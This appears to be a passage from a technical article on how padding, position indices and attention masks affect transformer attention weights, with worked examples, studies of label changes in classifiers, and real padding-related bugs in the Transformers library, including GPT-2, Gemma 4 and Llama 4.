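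Padding tokens still affect attention when their embeddings are zeros, because a key of zeros has a score of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* also points out that a zero embedding does not prevent padding from shifting the positions of later tokens.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left padding unmasked in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put between 1 and 128 padding tokens before each prompt and compared the models' internal vectors with those from the unpadded prompt. Similarity fell markedly in the two Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models, while the Gemma models were much more stable.

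Text quality followed a similar pattern. When asked "Are you a human?", the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered sensibly with up to four padding tokens. With eight, it gave an empty response, and with 16 or more it produced unrelated words, numbers and symbols. These models use RoPE, so a uniform shift of positions cannot explain the change. The likely cause is that the real tokens could attend to the padding, but Himelstein and colleagues did not measure how much attention the padding received.

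Some models use padding by design. *Padding Tone* (2025) compares attention maps from two image generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion XL. In FLUX, many padding tokens in the prompt had strong attention links to the main areas of the image. In Stable Diffusion XL, only the prompt and the token that marks its end had such links. When the researchers removed the padding, FLUX often left out important details, while Stable Diffusion XL's images remained consistent. A padding test on FLUX would therefore change an input the model uses, so a failure would not indicate a software fault.

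### Why the side of the padding matters

Under a causal mask, right padding cannot affect the real tokens' attention in exact arithmetic. A text of L tokens occupies columns 0 to L − 1, before any padding. Even without a padding mask, a real token's query in column i can attend only to columns 0 to i, which all contain real tokens. Right padding also leaves the real tokens' column positions unchanged. The same reasoning applies in every layer.

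Every attention pattern in a causal model will therefore pass this test, even if the pattern depends on absolute positions or the program has no padding mask. A pass is uninformative because only rounding or a fault in the causal mask itself could make the test fail.

Under a bidirectional mask, real tokens can attend to positions on their right, so extra right padding tests the padding mask. Left padding is a stronger test than right padding in both causal and bidirectional models.

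| Change | What it can reveal under a causal mask | What it can reveal under a bidirectional mask |
|---|---|---|
| More right padding | Rounding differences | Rounding differences; unmasked padding |
| More left padding, order positions | Rounding differences; unmasked padding | Rounding differences; unmasked padding |
| More left padding, column positions | Rounding differences; unmasked padding; dependence on absolute position | Rounding differences; unmasked padding; dependence on absolute position |

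Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run language models, recommends right padding for GPT-2 because the model uses absolute positions. But programs that generate several texts at once need left padding, which is safe with order positions.

*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* compares the two sides using Gemma 2, a RoPE model. The researchers fine-tuned versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters for language-understanding tasks. The average scores, out of 100, were:

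| Model and mask | Left padding | Right padding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, bidirectional | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| 2 billion parameters, causal | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| 9 billion parameters, bidirectional | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| 9 billion parameters, causal | 90.6 | 90.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The scores come from models fine-tuned with each kind of padding, so they show that Gemma can learn the tasks with either. The scores don't measure whether one trained model would keep the same attention weights if its padding moved to the other side.

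### Padded width in text classifiers

Kasa and colleagues tested the effect of padded width on 180 classifiers that they had trained from random initial weights. Half used the BERT architecture with right padding, and half used the GPT-2 architecture with left padding. All of them used learned absolute positions. For each architecture, they combined two methods of classification, three model sizes and five datasets, and trained each combination three times. The datasets covered film reviews, news topics and emotions.

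The experiment compared static with dynamic padding. Static padding extends every batch to the same maximum length, while dynamic padding extends each batch only to the length of its longest text. The trained model and the texts in each batch stayed the same.

Changing the width altered 35,591 of 176,778 labels (20.1%) in the GPT-2 classifiers and none of the 176,778 labels in the BERT classifiers. Among the models that clearly beat random guessing, the most sensitive changed 67% of its labels.

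The researchers also fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same datasets. GPT-2 changed 11,780 of 29,463 labels (40.0%). Qwen3, a decoder with left padding, and ModernBERT, an encoder with right padding, both use RoPE and changed no labels. The table leaves out the pretrained GPT-2.

| | Learned absolute positions | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| **Left padding** | GPT-2: 35,591 of 176,778 labels changed | Qwen3: 0 of 29,463 |
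| **Right padding** | BERT: 0 of 176,778 labels changed | ModernBERT: 0 of 29,463 |

The Qwen3 result shows that left padding does not necessarily change labels, and the BERT result shows that learned absolute positions do not necessarily change them either. Labels changed only where left padding moved tokens that carried learned absolute positions.

However, this comparison is between different models. Kasa and colleagues did not randomise the side of the padding within a model, so they had no left-padded BERT or right-padded GPT-2. Qwen3 and GPT-2 also differ in much more than their position encoding. Right padding does not shift position indices, so the BERT and ModernBERT results could not have shown a dependence on absolute position. They mainly suggest that the padding mask worked.

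The size of the effect also depends on how much the width changes. In one set of GPT-2 classifiers, switching between static and dynamic padding changed 9.9% of labels in batches of 8 but only 1.6% in batches of 256. A large batch is more likely to contain a long text, which brings its dynamic width close to the maximum. A test of attention should therefore set the widths directly and report them.

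Lower precision made little difference to the padding effect. In batches of 8, the effect was 9.9% in fp32, 10.4% in bf16 and about 8% in two 8-bit formats. Rounding therefore seems not to have been the main cause, though each rate comes from only 192 comparisons.

### Removing the effect and bringing it back

The theorem predicts that order positions will remove the effect. When Kasa and colleagues switched their ordinary GPT-2 classifiers to order positions, the average rate of changed labels fell to zero, from 16.25% for one classification method and 17.37% for the other. This is not a clean test, because a model trained with column positions can lose accuracy when the position rule changes.

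The researchers therefore trained new GPT-2 classifiers with order positions from the start. Changing the padded width altered none of the 25,986 labels. When they gave the same trained models column positions instead, 5,769 labels (22.2%) changed. The average rate was between 17.4% and 26.9% for every classification method and training run.

Restoring the effect ruled out a bug in which the experiment used the same width twice. Such a bug would also have left every label unchanged, but it could not have produced 5,769 changes when only the position rule differed.

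The 22.2% result shows that the position indices were enough to cause the effect. Some of the changes may come from unfamiliar input, because these models had learned from texts that always started at index 0 and column positions moved the texts to later indices. The figure therefore does not measure how strongly an ordinary GPT-2 classifier depends on position.

The effect could also be removed and restored on a CPU, so a fault in one graphics processor cannot explain it. On the CPU, changing the padding width changed 23.4% of labels on a dataset of film reviews and 7.8% on one of news articles when the model used column positions, but none on either when it used order positions.

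Using order positions instead of column positions in both training and testing did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Accuracy changed by −0.15 percentage points for one classification method and +0.32 for the other.

This experiment also partly makes up for the lack of a right-padded GPT-2 experiment. With order positions, a left-padded text has the same indices and permitted keys as a right-padded one, so in exact arithmetic the attention weights between real tokens must be the same. There is no equivalent experiment for a left-padded BERT, although the theorem predicts that its input would change with the width.

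Testing a classifier with no position encoding isolated the effect of the array shape. No predicted label changed, although the padded width changed for all 256 test texts. The largest change in any class score was 0.0000076, about the size of fp32 rounding errors.

### Changes to confident predictions

Padding also changed labels that rounding did not. Kasa and colleagues looked at predictions in which the leading class scored at least 4 higher than the runner-up, making it at least 55 times as probable. A new padding width changed 51 of 46,006 such labels on tasks with two classes and 312 of 74,745 on tasks with more. Lower precision and a move from GPU to CPU changed none in 3.65 million comparisons.

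Rounding errors rarely change a prediction when the top score is well above the others, but shifted positions change the model's input, so they can change the scores much more. A high-confidence prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass a padding test.

Changing the padding can also have a large effect on the predicted probabilities without changing the label. When the label stayed the same, the probabilities moved by an average total variation distance of 0.072 in the small GPT-2 classifiers and 0.144 in the large ones. The share of labels that changed was similar, at 25.0% in the small models and 26.4% in the large ones. The large models also had more layers and attention heads, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the greater movement.

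### From labels to attention weights

Kasa and colleagues measured labels and class scores, not attention. The changed labels do not prove that the GPT-2 classifiers had different attention weights, because the learned position embeddings also affect the value vectors.

The attention weights probably did change. Left padding with column positions shifts the position of every real token by the same amount, and Zhang and colleagues found large changes in attention scores from such shifts in pretrained GPT-2 models. But neither result shows how much a particular head in these classifiers changed. A head that attends to the previous token might keep most of its pattern while the label changes for another reason.

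For Qwen3, the theorem's proof is stronger evidence than the unchanged labels. If the software meets the conditions, the attention weights between real tokens must be the same at every width, apart from rounding. The labels are only a rough check of those conditions, because a fault that sends 1% of the attention to padding might not change any label. The same caution applies to the left-padding runs of Zhang and colleagues.

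Recording the attention weights in four runs would separate the three effects of padding:

| Run | Padding | Padding mask | Position indices of real tokens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not needed | Order | – |
| B | Left | On | Order | With A: effect of array shape |
| C | Left | On | Column | With B: effect of position indices |
| D | Left | Off | Order | With B: effect of visible padding |

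Runs B, C and D should have the same width so that their arrays have the same shape. The padding tokens also need position indices, which should be the same in B and D. In a correct program, B should match A within the numerical floor in every model. C should match B in a RoPE model but generally not in GPT-2. D should differ from B wherever the padding receives a noticeable share of the attention.

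Comparing B and C would show how much the diagonal stripe of a GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token depends on where the text begins. If the stripe stays the same while the label changes, the change in the label must come from other heads or from the value vectors.

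## Software faults found by changing the padding

By the width-invariance theorem, a program that masks its padding and numbers only the real tokens should give the same attention weights between those tokens at every padded width. A difference well above the numerical floor therefore points to a fault in the program. A sweep over pad lengths runs one text with zero, one, two, three and more padding tokens, and compares each run with the unpadded one. The lengths at which a difference appears help identify the fault.

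| Result of the sweep | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small differences of similar size at every length | Rounding |
| A difference from the first padding token on, in models of every kind | Unmasked padding |
| A difference from the first padding token on, only in models with learned absolute positions | Position indices that count the padding |
| No difference until the padded width passes a certain length | A sliding-window mask cut in the wrong place |
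| A large difference at isolated widths | An operation that fails for certain array sizes |
| The same attention but a different output | Scores read from the wrong token |

### A fault at one padded width in 32

Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified is an open model that accepts text, images and sound. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), it converts patches of pixels directly into vectors that enter the language model alongside the word vectors. It has no separate network for processing images. Hugging Face added the model to its Transformers software library in June 2026.

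In *Bug Report*, atbolsh, a user of the model, then found that one particular amount of left padding ruined its answers. The 282-token test prompt contained a picture of coloured squares and a question about which colours the model could see. The model ran in bf16. The test script added padding on the left, supplied order positions, and checked that the real tokens matched those of the unpadded prompt. It measured the model's next-token scores, not its attention.

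| Padding tokens | Padded width | Remainder after division by 32 | Largest change in any next-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 284 | 28 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 285 | 29 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 286 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 287 | 31 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 288 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **7** | **289** | **1** | **40.19** |
| 8 | 290 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 291 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 297 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 298 | 10 | 0.46 |
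| 63 | 345 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 346 | 26 | 0.41 |

Twelve of the 13 padding lengths changed the scores by 0.4 to 0.7, which is plausible for rounding in bf16. The remaining length, seven tokens, changed them by 57 times as much as the worst of the other twelve. Without padding, the words "I" and "The" tied for the highest score, 27.25. With seven padding tokens, the score for "I" fell to 8.94 and a special audio token scored highest, although the prompt contained no audio.

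The fault is easy to overlook in use because the program removes special tokens from the finished text. Without padding, the model wrote a sentence about red, yellow, green and blue squares on a light gray background. With seven padding tokens, it wrote a bare list of four colored rectangles, which looks like a slightly worse answer rather than a software fault.

Text-only prompts changed by no more than about 0.66 at any length tried, so the fault occurs only with an image. The padded prompt failed in the same way alone and alongside a second prompt, which rules out batch size as the cause. Two versions of Transformers gave bit-identical results, so the failure was not random.

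The first version of the report left open whether the trigger was seven padding tokens or a total width of 289. After further tests, atbolsh concluded that the fault occurs only when the padded width is one more than a multiple of 32. For this prompt, the next failures should occur at 39 and 71 padding tokens.

It is less clear whether an unpadded prompt of 289 tokens is safe. The second prompt in the batch had that length, and its scores differed by at most 0.55 from those it got when it was run alone. But both runs had a width of 289, so comparing them would not reveal a fault that affected both equally.

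A Google employee replied that the company could reproduce the problem and had passed it to an internal team. The discussion does not establish the cause, but atbolsh suspected either the attention mask for the image or the placement of the image vectors in the sequence.

Comparing runs with six and seven padding tokens could distinguish these explanations. If the vectors entering the first layer differ at the image tokens, the program has misplaced the image. If those vectors match but the first layer's attention weights differ, the fault is in the mask or the attention calculation.

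However, the model ran with PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a fast function that returns the output of attention but not the weights. To record the weights, a tester would have to compute them with a slower routine, and the fault might not occur there. If it disappeared, that would suggest the fault lies in the fast function or the way the program calls it.

A test of a single pad length, chosen at random, would have had a 1 in 32 chance of finding this fault. Padding to a multiple of 8 or 64, as programs often do, would never have found it, because those widths are even and every failing width is odd. Testing pad lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 would also have missed it with this prompt. The 13 lengths in the report cover only 13 of the 32 possible remainders, so finding the fault took some luck. Any 32 consecutive lengths would cover all the remainders.

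### Position indices that count the padding

The GPT-2 fault appears at every pad length. The programmer who repaired it explains in *Batch generation with GPT2* that the text-generation routine passed no position indices to the model, so the model numbered the columns from zero, including the padding.

In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, a user, wangkuiyi, gave GPT-2 the text "Hello, my dog is cute", and the model continued with a sentence about a puppy. With four padding tokens on the left, it repeated "hello" ten times. The padding mask was correct, but the seven real tokens had moved from indices 0–6 to 4–10. Joao Gante, one of the library's developers, replied that the mistake was the missing position indices.

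The repair computes order positions from the padding mask. It counts the ones in the mask up to each token and subtracts one:

| | Filler | Filler | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total minus one | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The padding also needs a valid index, so the script for Gemma 4 replaces −1 with 0. The choice of index does not affect the real tokens as long as the mask works.

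The repair applied to text generation only. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that during training the GPT-2 code still numbered the columns regardless of the mask. The advice was to pad on the right in training and on the left in generation, or to supply the position indices explicitly. A tester who calls the model directly to record its attention weights also bypasses the generation routine, so the attention map may show a fault that does not occur when the same model generates text. Hugging Face's *TF* records a separate repair for the version of GPT-2 written for TensorFlow, another programming framework.

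### Mask values that add up

Older GPT-2 code blocked a key by lowering its score by 10,000 instead of setting it to minus infinity. If both the causal and padding masks blocked the same key, its score was lowered by 20,000.

The problem came up in a GitHub discussion reproduced in Lightrun's *GPT model `generate()` function not correctly skipping the padding tokens*. A user had put masked tokens at different places in the same text and found that the outputs of GPT-Neo, a model similar to GPT-2, differed in the fourth decimal place. Patrick von Platen, a maintainer of Transformers, replied in December 2021 that the unequal penalties were a likely cause, since GPT-2 can produce very large scores, and suggested trying minus infinity instead.

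This explanation requires extreme scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to zero once its score is about 104 below the highest in its row. A penalty of 10,000 could therefore fail only if the blocked key's score was about 9,900 above the best permitted key's. Rounding error is a simpler explanation, because moving the masked tokens can change the order in which the program adds up the other tokens' contributions.

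Unequal penalties have a much clearer effect on the padding tokens' own rows. Suppose "the cat sat" has two padding tokens on the left and all scores are zero before masking. The table gives the penalties and resulting weights for three of the five queries.

| Query | Padding 1 | Padding 2 | the | cat | sat | Weights, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding 1 | −10,000 | −20,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
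| Padding 2 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| the | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The padding tokens have no permitted key, so every score in their rows falls by at least 10,000. The softmax cancels this common penalty, so the padding tokens attend to all three real tokens, which come later and should be hidden from them. The row for "the" is correct.

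Such rows are harmless if the program ignores the padding's output. The program described in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* probably did not. A user ran a small version of GPT-2 with left padding in two versions of the library. The output for the real tokens was the same in both, but the output for the padding differed, and so did the scores of a classifier that used the model's output. An invariance test restricted to real tokens would have correctly found no fault in the attention, because the mistake was to let the padding influence the classifier.

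### Rows without a permitted key

A mask value of minus infinity prevents padding from attending to later tokens, but if every key in a row is blocked, the row becomes NaN ("not a number"), and any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN.

In the first layer, only the padding's output becomes NaN. In the second layer, a real token gives the padding a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is NaN. The head's output for the real token is a sum that includes this product, so it is NaN too. A mask that gives the padding a weight of exactly zero therefore does not keep NaN out of the real tokens' outputs. The forum thread *nn.MultiheadAttention throwing NaNs for entire batch* includes attention code that fills blocked scores with minus infinity.

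Under a causal mask, a single padding token on the left is enough to cause this fault. It never appears with right padding, because each padding token can attend to the real tokens before it. Tests that vary only the amount of right padding would therefore miss it.

Adding masks together can also produce empty rows by accident. Some programs use -65,504, the lowest finite number in the 16-bit format fp16, as the penalty. Where two such masks overlap, the sum overflows to minus infinity. One remedy is to let each padding token attend to itself. Its output is still meaningless but finite, so a weight of zero can cancel it.

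### An inverted mask in Llama 4

Programs also store masks in different forms, and converting one to another can reverse the meaning. The code change *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* describes and repairs such a mistake in software for Meta's Llama 4 model. The program converted a numeric mask to true and false values before passing it to PyTorch's attention function.

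| Pair of tokens | Number in the mask | After conversion | Meaning in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 0 | False | Blocked |
| Blocked | Large negative number | True | Permitted |

With an inverted causal mask, a token in an unpadded text can attend only to later tokens, and the last token has no permitted key. With left padding, the real tokens can also attend to the padding, because the padding mask is inverted too. A sweep over padding lengths would therefore show a difference as soon as one padding token is added. The programmer who fixed the fault suspected that nobody had thoroughly tested this version of the attention code.

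### Sliding windows cut in the wrong place

A layer with a sliding window can save memory by storing only the most recent keys. The program must then cut the padding mask to the same columns. Suppose the window holds four keys and "the cat sat down" has two padding tokens on the left, so the full mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Part of the mask used | Values applied to "the", "cat", "sat", "down" | Result |
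|---|---|---|
| Last four columns | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Correct |
| First four columns | 0, 0, 1, 1 | "the" and "cat" blocked |

Without padding, the full mask contains only ones, so both cuts give the same result and the mistake goes unnoticed.

The Transformers library had a fault of this general type in models that combine sliding-window layers with ordinary ones, including Gemma 2. Cyrilvallez (2025) explains in *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache* that the library cut the mask wrongly whenever the sequence was longer than the window, and that with padding the models generated "garbage". The fix, merged in January 2025, gives each layer the position where the current sequence ends so that it can select the right columns of the mask.

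The first version of the repair removed a step that trimmed the padding mask, but FlashAttention 2 still needed that step. This attention routine uses the mask to remove the padding before it computes attention, so the mask must be as long as the stored keys. A reviewer noticed the error. Cyrilvallez then added tests that compare the attention routines and reported that all the tests passed.

A sweep with a short text would not find this fault. If the window is 4,096 tokens, a 282-token prompt would need 3,815 padding tokens to exceed it. It is easier to start with a text of about 4,090 tokens and add padding until the width passes 4,096. If the difference appears at that point and remains at greater widths, the window is the likely cause.

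### Scores read from the wrong token

Some padding faults do not change any of the attention weights between real tokens. To generate text, Transformers reads the next-token scores from the last column, as the code quoted in *The effect of padding_side* shows. If "the cat sat" has two padding tokens on the right, the last column contains padding, so the program predicts what follows the padding instead of what follows "sat".

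Correct position indices do not solve this problem. A reply in *Batch generation with GPT2* warns that GPT-2 never learned to continue a text after padding and will produce gibberish. The program has to pad on the left or track the column that holds each text's last real token. Transformers now pads on the left automatically in its standard text-generation tool for decoders, according to *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. The same change made its warning about right padding more reliable by checking the padding mask.

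Comparing both attention and output distinguishes this fault from the others. If the output changes when the padding moves to the other side, but the last real token's vectors match in every layer, the program is reading the wrong column.

### Padding left unmasked on purpose

Himelstein and colleagues did not mask the padding in their ten chat models because this fault occurs in practice. If a program does not pass a padding mask to the Transformers library, the model may process the padding as real text.

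Their finding that the internal vectors changed most in the Llama 2 and smallest Qwen models is based on the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without padding, averaged over all layers and 128 prompts. This average can hide a local change. If one of 32 layers had a similarity of 0.5 and the others were unchanged, the average would still be 0.98.

Himelstein and colleagues measured text quality by comparing the models' answers to 128 questions with reference answers. They used BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. Both scores dropped sharply in the two Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B with four or more padding tokens. Qwen 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B also lost a lot of quality. The Gemma models kept high scores at every padding length, and in some cases improved.

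A program could leave the padding unmasked in Gemma and still produce good text, so reading a model's output may not reveal a missing mask. The study did not record attention weights, so it does not show whether Gemma's heads gave the padding little weight or something else limited its effect. In either case, checking that the weight on padding is exactly zero would detect the missing mask.

### Automatic tests in software libraries

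Developers can run padding tests automatically whenever someone changes a library. *Generate* (Gante, 2024), a code change to the Transformers library, added two such tests. Each test gives Llama 2 7B two short prompts and has it generate up to ten tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The test then repeats the run with extra left padding and requires exactly the same text. One test stores keys and values in memory that grows with the text, and the other uses memory of a fixed size.

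These tests require the text to match exactly, but the scores behind it can still change a lot. If each chosen token scores 5 higher than the runner-up, every score can move by 2.4 without changing the text, according to the margin rule of Kasa and colleagues applied to scores. But if two tokens are nearly tied, harmless rounding can make the test fail.

The script for Gemma 4 has the same weakness. atbolsh expected a correct program to produce changes of less than about 1, but the script raises an alarm only if the most likely token changes. In the unpadded run, two tokens were tied as most likely, so a small rounding difference could have set off a false alarm, though none of the 12 normal runs did so.

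Another library test, *provide a test for rotary embeddings with left padding*, examines attention directly. According to its description, it checks whether left padding leaves the attention scores of a RoPE model unchanged. The description gives no tolerance, but the numerical floor would be a suitable one.

Comparing attention patterns under different padding can detect wrong distances between tokens even if the output stays the same. But a test that compares only the pre-softmax scores between real tokens can miss unmasked padding in the first layer, because the extra keys change the attention weights but not those scores. Checking the weights on the padding as well would detect this fault.

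The choice of inputs matters as much as the tolerance. Gante's tests use text-only prompts and pad them to a length that is a multiple of a chosen number. The Gemma 4 fault appears only when the input includes an image and the padded width is odd, so tests of this design would miss it whenever the chosen number is even, however small their tolerance.

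## Changing the attention mask

A new mask can change an attention map even if every query and key stays the same. The effect is easiest to calculate for a head whose attention scores are all equal. Its scores don't depend on content or position, so the mask alone determines its map.

### A head with equal scores

If all scores are equal under a causal mask, the token in place i gives each of its i permitted keys a weight of 1/i. Averaged over all T queries, the first token receives

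(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

For four tokens this is 0.521, while the last token averages only 0.0625. Other masks give other averages:

| Mask over four tokens | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |
| Bidirectional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sliding window of two tokens | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Prefix of two tokens | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

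Attention to early tokens is evidence of a preference only if it exceeds the baseline set by uniform attention with the same mask and text length. Under a causal mask, the first token's average share of uniform attention falls from 0.521 in a four-token text to 0.074 at 64 tokens and 0.007 at 1,024. An average weight of 0.55 on the first token is therefore close to the baseline in a four-token text but more than seven times the baseline in a 64-token text.

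Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having an attention sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. They use texts of 64 tokens, where a head that scores all tokens equally falls far below that threshold. In texts of fewer than ten tokens, any such head would count as having a sink.

Averaging only over the queries that can attend to a token reduces the slope but does not remove it. For four tokens with equal scores, the causal averages are 0.521, 0.361, 0.292 and 0.25. A better correction is to multiply each weight by the number of permitted keys in its row. If the scores are equal, every permitted weight then becomes 1, while a weight of 0.5 on the first token becomes 2 in the fourth row and 50 in the hundredth.

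A head can match this baseline on average and still have learned something. The forum post *positional kernels of attention heads* gives the example of heads that look for earlier copies of the current token. These heads favour no particular position because the copies can be anywhere. Their attention on any one text may still be sharply focused.

### Three tests of a mask

Testers can answer different questions by comparing two implementations of the same mask, applying a new mask to a trained model, or training separate models under different masks.

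| Comparison | Expected attention weights | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same mask, two programs | Equal within the numerical floor | A software fault |
| Same trained model, new mask | Predictable in the first layer only | How far the model's patterns depend on the mask |
| Models trained under different masks | No exact prediction | How the mask affects what a model learns |

Two implementations of the same mask should agree on every text, so comparing them can reveal faults such as the inverted mask in Llama 4. A test of a sliding-window mask needs a text longer than the window.

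Small errors at the edge of the window are also easy to miss. If one program allows 4,096 keys and the other 4,097, the weights in a head with equal scores differ by only 0.02%, which is too little to show up in bf16. Checking which weights are exactly zero reveals the extra key.

One can also check a causal mask with just one program by replacing the last token of the text. Earlier tokens may not attend to it, so their rows should stay the same in every layer.

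Changing a trained model's attention mask does not change its first-layer scores, which depend only on the tokens and their positions. If a tester removes a causal mask, the last token's first-layer weights should not change either, since that token could already attend to the whole text. For earlier tokens, the first-layer weights on the keys that the causal mask allowed should match their original values once the tester rescales them to sum to one.

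In later layers, the vectors already contain information from tokens that the old mask blocked, so the scores change too. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), a study of image models, warns that the effect of masking a pretrained model is hard to predict because masking rescales the whole row of attention weights.

Tokens near the start of a text gain the most context when a causal mask is removed. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) compares causal and bidirectional attention in models that process images and text. It uses simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to identify what each image patch shows. Accuracy for the first patch was 62% with causal attention and 76% with bidirectional attention, compared with 71% and 79% for the third. The experiment measured the information in the vectors, not attention.

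Separately trained models are harder to compare because a head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Similar patterns can appear in different heads even when two training runs use the same mask. The comparison therefore has to use summary statistics, such as the share of heads with a sink, and should include several runs per mask.

### Absolute position in the softmax denominator

As mentioned earlier, a causal mask makes RoPE attention depend on absolute position through the softmax denominator. In the derivation by Ruscio and colleagues, f(i − j) is the score between a query at position i and a key at position j, counted from zero, and the attention weight is

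a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The size of the effect depends on how much each new term adds to Zᵢ. The table shows the weight on the previous token in two heads.

| Query position | Equal scores | Score falls by 1/2 per token of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.239 |

The weight soon levels off in the head that scores near tokens higher, because distant keys add almost nothing to the denominator, but it keeps falling in the head with equal scores.

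This is consistent with the invariance of RoPE under a position shift, because adding 100 to every position index doesn't change the number of earlier tokens, on which the denominator depends.

Position can also reach the attention weights through position tags that earlier layers have written into the vectors. To measure the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues fitted two regressions to each head, using 4,000 query–key pairs from 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. One regression predicts the score from distance alone, with a separate average for every distance. The other also uses the positions of the query and the key. The measure is the additional share of variance that position explains:

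ΔR² = R² with distance and position − R² with distance alone

They then removed the causal mask without retraining the models and measured ΔR² again.

| ΔR² | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries, causal mask | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0182 |
| All queries, mask removed | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| **Share left** | **35%** | **9%** | **12%** |
| Queries 0–4, causal mask | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
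| Queries 0–4, mask removed | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Queries 5–11, causal mask | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| Queries 5–11, mask removed | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.078 |

Position explained only 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance on average across heads, but 24% in one Mistral head. The effect was much stronger for the first five queries, where the denominator changes fastest. In Llama, it was about the same for random tokens as for ordinary text, so the meaning of the text did not cause it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect declined once texts were longer than about 80 tokens, as expected if most of it comes from early queries.

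### Whether the two sources add up

Ruscio and colleagues treat ΔR² under the causal mask as the sum of its value without the mask, which they attribute to the vectors, and a remainder, which they attribute to the mask. They say the two parts are approximately additive, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

For queries 5 to 11, subtracting the two values gives the mask a contribution of −0.010 in Llama and −0.008 in Mistral. A separate share of variance cannot be negative, but Ruscio and colleagues report that these differences are within the statistical uncertainty, so the true contribution could be zero or slightly positive. Even zero would be surprising, because the number of permitted keys doubles from 6 to 12 over this range. By the same subtraction, the mask accounts for 77% of the effect in Qwen.

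Shares of variance add only if the two sources are uncorrelated. Suppose that for each step in some measure of position, the vectors raise the logarithm of the attention weight by 2 and the denominator lowers it by 3, for a net decrease of 1. Variance grows with the square of the slope, so removing the mask, and with it the denominator's effect, would raise the variance due to position from 1 to 4 in relative units. If both effects had the same sign, the combined variance would be 25, although the separate variances are 4 and 9.

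Removing the causal mask also leaves the denominator dependent on position. Every query then has the same number of keys, but their distances from the query still vary with its position. A token in the middle has neighbours on both sides, while the first token has them only on its right. If the score falls by 1/2 per token in both directions, the first token of a long text gives its nearest neighbour a weight of 0.239, while a token in the middle gives each nearest neighbour 0.149. The effect disappears completely only in a head with equal scores. Some of what Ruscio and colleagues attribute to the vectors could therefore come from the edges of the text.

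The paper defines the regression as using scores, which the softmax denominator cannot affect within the same layer. Removing the mask should therefore leave the scores and ΔR² unchanged in the first layer, yet the paper reports that ΔR² in Mistral's first layer fell to about half. The regression may have used attention weights or their logarithms, which depend on the denominator. Otherwise, the first-layer result points to an error.

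The results by layer are also inconsistent with the overall results. In Llama, 50% to 70% of the effect remained in every layer without the mask, but only 35% remained overall. An overall share cannot be lower than the share in every layer. The same inconsistency appears in Qwen (15% to 30% in each layer, 9% overall) and Mistral (at least about 50% in each layer, 12% overall).

As an indirect check of additivity, the researchers disabled RoPE in two ways, by removing its rotations and by scrambling their speeds. They argue that the two changes had nearly the same effect, which is true in Mistral, where ΔR² rose by factors of 2.14 and 2.12, but less so in Qwen, where the factors were 3.24 and 2.42. Both changes also left the causal mask in place, so they are weak evidence of how the mask's contribution combines with the vectors'.

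A direct test would save each layer's input vectors from a causal run and a bidirectional run, then compute that layer's attention from each set under both masks.

| Vectors saved from | Causal mask in this layer | Bidirectional mask in this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal run | A | B |
| Bidirectional run | C | D |

If A to D are the values of ΔR² measured on the logarithms of the weights, A − B is the direct effect of the mask and A − C is the effect of the changed vectors. The two effects are additive if A − B equals C − D. The published experiment compares only A with D.

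The derivation of the denominator's effect does not assume additivity, and the large drop for the first five queries in all three models supports it. The percentages for each source are much less certain.

### Models trained under different masks

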